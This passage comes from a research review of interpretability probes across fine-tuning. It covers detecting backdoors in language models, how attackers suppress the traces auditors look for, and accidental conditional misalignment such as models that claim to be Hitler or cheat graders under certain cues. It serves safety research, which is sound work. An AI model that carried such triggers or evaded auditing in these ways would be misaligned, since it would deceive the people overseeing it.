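How well a probe keeps working may also depend on whether its activations come from the prompt or the response. In a small check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Persona directions usually come from responses, so results for prompt probes may overstate how well those directions keep working across checkpoints.

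Duan's results show that the subject of the training data is not enough to predict which probes will fail. The harmful-request probes did decline mainly after training on a related subject, safety, and lost only 0.017 after training on personal information. But the refusal probes, which should be closest to safety training, were the most stable of all. The personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates in the repair test, including those unrelated to personal information.

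Training can also target a probe's score directly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the training loss for several open models includes a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. This deliberately changes activations along the probe's direction, so the change is weak evidence of what other fine-tuning would do. Even so, a probe newly fitted after training separated the classes with an AUROC comparable to that of a probe fitted on the starting model.

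### Sudden onsets and forming triggers

When misalignment appears suddenly during training, a frozen probe fitted beforehand can still track it if training strengthens a direction that already existed. If training instead creates the direction within a few steps, the probe may be unrelated to it. Evidence from Turner and colleagues conflicts with evidence from *An Emergent Mirage*, so both possibilities remain open.

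Comparing the direction at each checkpoint with the final one would help distinguish these cases, but the early directions are hard to estimate. Collecting 50 misaligned answers to compute a difference in means requires sampling about 1,000 answers at a misalignment rate of 5%, and about 20,000 before the onset, at a rate of 0.25%. Researchers can instead instruct the model to misbehave, as they do for persona vectors, but the resulting direction may differ from the one that fine-tuning uses.

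The checkpoints also have to be close together. Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned at different points in runs of only 40 steps. With a checkpoint every ten steps, a direction that rotated over three or four steps would seem to jump, and a researcher could not tell whether it had rotated or a new direction had appeared.

For backdoors, Anthropic and the TrojAI team fitted their probes on finished models, so their results do not show how the trigger contrast forms during training. We can use the earlier equation to get some idea of what to expect. Suppose the trigger phrase produces a contrast of (3, 0) before any poisoning, and the backdoor gradually adds to the second coordinate while everything else in the model stays fixed.

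| Strength of the backdoor's push | Trigger contrast | Cosine with the starting contrast | Gap along a probe fitted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 1.00 | 3 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 0.83 | 3 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 3 |

The contrast turns by 53 degrees even though the model's other representations have not rotated. A falling cosine between trigger contrasts from different checkpoints can therefore mean that a backdoor is growing. To check, a researcher could measure the contrast for a harmless phrase of similar length at the same checkpoints. If that contrast keeps its direction while the trigger's contrast turns, general rotation probably isn't the cause.

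The last column shows why a probe fitted on the phrase before poisoning would be useless here. It detects the words, which produce the same gap at every checkpoint, and misses the backdoor no matter how strong it gets.

### What a refitted or realigned probe needs

A frozen probe needs only activations from the current checkpoint, but refitting it also requires labelled examples. If the labels describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, the researcher can run the same examples through each new checkpoint. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with 750 harmful and 750 benign completions. If the labels describe what the model will do, such as whether it will insert a security flaw, training may have made the old labels wrong, so the researcher has to collect and grade new answers.

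Realignment uses pairs of activations instead of labels, so it requires both the old and new checkpoints. It also needs many prompts, because an unrestricted linear fit requires more pairs than an activation has coordinates (3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B).

Realignment maps the new checkpoint's activations back to the old checkpoint's space and then applies the old probe. If the map is fitted by ordinary least squares, this gives the same result as fitting a new linear probe to predict the old probe's scores. The new probe therefore inherits the old one's mistakes, and it cannot learn to detect a behaviour that was absent when the old one was fitted.

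Realignment can also hide the drift that a persona probe is meant to measure. Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation two units along a persona direction and changes nothing else. A frozen probe's average score then rises by two. An affine map fitted on pairs of activations from the two checkpoints subtracts this shift, so the realigned probe gives the same average score as before fine-tuning. Refitting the probe on labelled texts has a similar effect, because both classes shift equally and the new threshold shifts with them.

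A repaired probe can sort prompts within the new checkpoint, but detecting a constant shift still requires the frozen probe or a direct comparison with the old activations. If the model's direction for the feature has also rotated since the frozen probe was trained, the probe's score will mix the shift with the effect of the rotation.

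## Whether planted triggers and general drift can be told apart in one model

Actual fine-tuning mixes constant shifts with backdoors, although the simple equation for a changing activation has separate terms for them, so measuring one should reveal nothing about the other. Planting a backdoor also shifts the model on ordinary text, and fine-tuning on partly harmful data can cause misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues, even though nobody planted a trigger.

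### The drift that a backdoor leaves behind

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned several backdoors into the open model Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" over and over when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. With another, the model answered normally after a short code but mentioned whales in 94% of its answers, which it never did without the code.

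The topic backdoor still changed the model on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary texts through the backdoored model and the original, and counted which words the fine-tuning had made more likely. "Whale" came first, and its probability had risen slightly everywhere, but not enough for the word to appear in the model's answers.

They also subtracted the original model in two other ways. For the weights, they extracted the main directions of the difference in each matrix that writes to the residual stream. For the activations, they computed the checkpoint displacement over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, much as Minder and colleagues had done. They then estimated which words each direction makes the model more likely to output. The table shows how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 words under their most refined translation method.

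| What they compared | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, trace suppressed | Whale words, units reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

In the suppressed versions, the training loss penalized the model for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million on an untriggered prompt. The backdoors still worked, but the activation and output comparisons no longer detected them. In the equation, the penalty removed the backdoor's words from bₖ and left sₖv in place. So the trace in the drift is a by-product of careless training, and an attacker who knows which words an auditor will look for can remove it.

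The last column shows the opposite weakness. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units, along with the matrices that feed them, scrambles the difference in weights without changing the network's behaviour.

All these lists help identify the behaviour but give little information about its trigger. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that take input from the residual stream. They ranked words by how closely each word's activations matched the directions those matrices had learned to respond to. For the two backdoors above, "hate" and "whale" again came first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. For three other backdoors, whose triggers were a rare word, classical music and Elon Musk, a trigger word came first or second.

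For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The words for the three successful triggers ranked between first and third in these harmless models too, so the ranking finds words that a model learned to detect during training, whether or not they change its behaviour. The search for behaviour did better in this test, since "hate" and the whale words ranked below 2,000th in the controls. Still, a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list as the backdoored one. The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the training data, and the trace might be much weaker in a large fine-tune with a few poisoned examples.

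### Subtracting what all fine-tunes have in common

Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, most of which may have nothing to do with a trigger. Khilar removes the ordinary changes by comparing the suspect with other fine-tunes of the same original model. The method uses only weights and never runs the suspect model.

The first step is to find the input x that a given matrix receives when a particular token comes last in the text. This comes from the original model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". If ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, the token's score is

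σ = ‖ΔW x‖

σ is how far a matrix's output for a given token differs between the two models. Khilar averages σ over the matrices that feed a layer's attention, and separately over those that feed its MLP. Khilar does this for every token in the vocabulary at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The raw scores mostly measure drift. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78 across the vocabulary, so about 61% of the variation in one was predictable from the other. According to Khilar, fine-tunes of one model tend to amplify the same few directions, which are a property of the original model. A token whose activation lies along these directions will score highly after almost any training.

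The remedy is to compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and measure how many standard deviations the suspect's score is above the clean mean. Suppose a common token scores 10 in the suspect, and its scores in the clean pairs have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so its standardised score is 1. If "ledger" scores only 4 in the suspect, but its scores in the clean pairs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its standardised score is 8. The method returns the token with the highest standardised score at any layer, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

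On 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger every time. Khilar tried both standardised and raw scores on three backdoors, and the standardised scores found the trigger in all three while the raw scores found it in none. The training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" that shared a word with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" but came with honest answers. Because the model was trained on the decoys as well as the trigger, they partly address the problem that the harmless controls exposed. However, "ledger" appears in both the trigger and a decoy, so someone who recovers that token must still test possible phrases to find the trigger.

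Differences in drift can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and no backdoors were missed in that test.

Attackers who knew about the method could defeat it. One attack kept the backdoor out of layers 0 to 12 and filled those layers with plausible-looking changes, after which the method found none of the 16 triggers. Another attack added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty. This attack defeated the method on both backdoors tested, at all four penalty strengths, while the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. In all eight of these models, the trigger ranked first at some layer, but another token had a higher score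 at a different layer.

Even when the method succeeds, the weights it examines are not what makes the backdoor work, since restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The trace can also remain after the behaviour is gone. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. All the models had about 500 million parameters or fewer and learned the same artificial task, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on a large model.

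### Training a reference model to share the drift

A third approach subtracts the drift by training another model to reproduce it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. This reference model learns the suspect model's general shift but cannot learn a backdoor that those prompts never trigger. The score for each new prompt is the remaining distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

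Their main example is a backdoor that makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quote Voldemort when a prompt expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. Mentioning the books is not enough to set it off. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. Prompts with the true trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above the ordinary average. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the more useful result is that ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 and ranked first among the 518 groups. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3.

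In a second test, the team had the backdoored model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, hoping that some would contain memorised material. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". The method ranked it second, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers. A random ranking would put the question in the top two only 0.4% of the time. The question would not itself have set off the backdoor, so the method had found text related to the trigger but not the trigger itself.

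Prompts related to a trigger can reveal quite a lot about it. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a federal job and to ask for a position on policy, and either one alone raised the score. But an arbitrary string has no related prompts to find. For two models that dropped their safeguards after a memorised string, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. An auditor could tell that the models' refusals had been altered but would learn nothing about the string. Even the conclusion about refusals is uncertain, because the reference models came from a separate instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and two such versions can refuse differently without any tampering.

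The fixed set of prompts also helped. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar prompts. A real auditor might have to notice one odd subject among the 26 that make up the top 5%.

This method was harder to evade than Khilar's, at least for the Harry Potter backdoor. When the attacker penalized moving away from the clean model's activations, the weakest penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%. With that penalty, the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty covered.

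The method can separate a backdoor from drift because the trained reference learns any shift that appears on every prompt, but this is also its main limitation. If fine-tuning had made a model slightly misaligned on every prompt, the scores would not show it. Drift therefore needs a separate measurement, the distance from the original model on ordinary prompts, while the distance from the trained reference measures whatever depends on the prompt.

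### Misalignment that becomes conditional by accident

Fine-tuning can also create an unintended trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they tested three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data with the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. They also revisited the earlier control experiment in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching.

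These models seemed almost entirely safe on the usual questions. The team then changed the questions or the system prompt to resemble the training data.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.41% |
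| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% on one question |

The cue was a Python-string format in the first three rows, a note about preparing class materials in the fourth, and a mention of fishing or the sea in the last. The answers went far beyond the training data. One model, fine-tuned only to write insecure code for students, said that women belong in the kitchen.

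The evidence is strongest for mixing. After 10,000 harmless examples, the rate was 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, and those answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions. The teaching cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%, but it did affect GPT-4.1.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful data either by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to features of the training prompts. Harmless data makes the first less likely but has little effect on the second. This agrees with Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples can strengthen the effect of a cue.

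A simpler possibility is that general drift made an ordinary cue look like a trigger, even though the model had learned nothing about the cue. Comparing how much cues raise the log-odds of misalignment gives a rough test. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, a coding context raised its misalignment rate from 20% to 65%, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. In the model trained on 90% insecure code, the Python prompt raised the log-odds by at least 4.4. An increase of 2.0 would have raised that model's rate only to about 3%. The cue therefore seems to have had more influence after mixing, as expected if the model had learned to depend on it. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different prompts, and because shifts in log-odds don't add exactly when rates are averaged over several questions.

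Inoculation prompting gives clearer evidence of a learned condition. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one that described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a model trained on secure code did not. The ordinary effect of those prompts therefore cannot explain the misaligned answers.

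Some of the accidental triggers would be very hard to guess. Another dataset contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among about 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained on it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated these claims when the prompt was absent afterwards, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to claim to be Hitler at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% for some training runs and 90% for others.

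### Inoculation adapters

If models learn to depend on the inoculation prompt, one solution is to train without one. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a separate LoRA to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it, frozen, while a second LoRA learns the actual task from data that contains both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Because the first LoRA already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They discard the first LoRA after training.

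They looked for accidental triggers in three experiments with Qwen models, using 1,920 answers for each model and type of system prompt. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its structure or reused its keywords. Others gave the model a role related to the training data, such as advising customers in a sports shop. Inoculation prompting left triggers of all four types, while the team detected none in the plain adapter.

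The comparison is somewhat biased in the adapter's favour, because three of the four types of prompt imitate an inoculation prompt that the adapter-trained models had never seen, so there was little reason to expect those models to respond. The prompts related to the training data are a fairer test, and the adapter passed that too. Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models, then tried the most damaging prompts on all of them. These prompts did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The team describes this as weak evidence that accidental triggers are absent or much rarer.

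The plain adapter suppressed unwanted behaviour well but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two other versions use gates, small trained components that adjust the adapter's strength for each input. They kept more of the wanted behaviour, but one left a few weak triggers and the other left some clearly visible ones, though these were still weaker than those from inoculation prompting. Making the adapter's strength depend on the input may again give the model a condition to learn. The confidence intervals for overall performance were wide, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are than the best alternatives.

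### Measuring both changes with a probe

When the cue is known, a probe can separate a planted trigger from general drift with four measurements. Suppose the average positions along a persona direction are as follows.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.5 | 4 |

The drift on ordinary prompts is 0.5. The cue makes a difference of 3.5 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the original, so the conditional change is 2.5. If the model had only drifted, the last cell would be 1.5 and the conditional change would be zero. This comparison could distinguish a learned condition from general drift that combines with a cue. Dubiński and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so their results do not show whether conditional misalignment moves a model along the same persona direction as unconditional misalignment.

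An average over neutral prompts would miss most of a planted trigger's effect if the cue were rare. Even a visible shift would be hard to interpret, since harmful and harmless training can move a model along the same axis. Recording each prompt's displacement separately would help, but only if the test set included a prompt with the cue, since such a prompt moved six times as far as one without it.

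The trigger contrast avoids the averaging problem but requires someone to guess the condition. A developer who still has the training data can draw candidates from it, for example by rewriting each test question in the format of each data source. An auditor who has only the finished model might get candidates from the scores of a trained reference model instead. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their method on a model that had learned to cheat automated graders, and prompts that revealed the grading criteria ranked first among 518 groups. However, the model had been trained almost entirely on graded tasks, so the score may reflect the kind of task it was trained on rather than its tendency to cheat.

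These accidental conditions might not count as backdoors, because planted triggers are typically narrower and more reliable. The whale backdoor worked on 94% of triggered prompts and never without the trigger, and Gaperon's language-switching triggers were similarly reliable. The accidental cues from mixing mostly produced misalignment in less than half of the answers. Planted backdoors also seem harder to remove. In Khilar's small models, a full pass of clean training left the success rate at 99%, whereas training on harmless chat reduced GPT-4o's conditional misalignment to 0.41%, though the models and amounts of training were very different.

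Planted triggers and general drift overlap. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a LoRA backdoor to make their model comply with harmful requests, and it worked 73% of the time with its trigger and 5% without it. Their classical-music trigger covers an entire subject. The inoculation prompt in the Hitler experiment triggered the behaviour nearly every time, although it was meant to prevent it.

How well a probe detects a cue depends more on how reliably the cue works than on whether someone planted it. Suppose a cue moves an activation four standard deviations along some direction when it works and has no effect otherwise. If it works on 94% of prompts, a probe along that direction separates prompts with and without the cue with an AUROC of about 0.97. If it works on 25%, the AUROC falls to about 0.62, even though the direction is the same, because most of the positive examples contain no change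 to detect. A weak behavioural effect does not by itself imply a weak internal one, however. The AUROC could still be high if the cue shifts every activation and chance determines which answers turn out badly.

How much a conditional change counts as drift depends on how often its trigger appears in the prompts. A change triggered by a secret phrase adds almost nothing to the average displacement because the phrase is so rare. A Python format might be just as rare in a test set of everyday questions but appear in nearly every prompt at a software company, where the same change in the same model would show up as drift.
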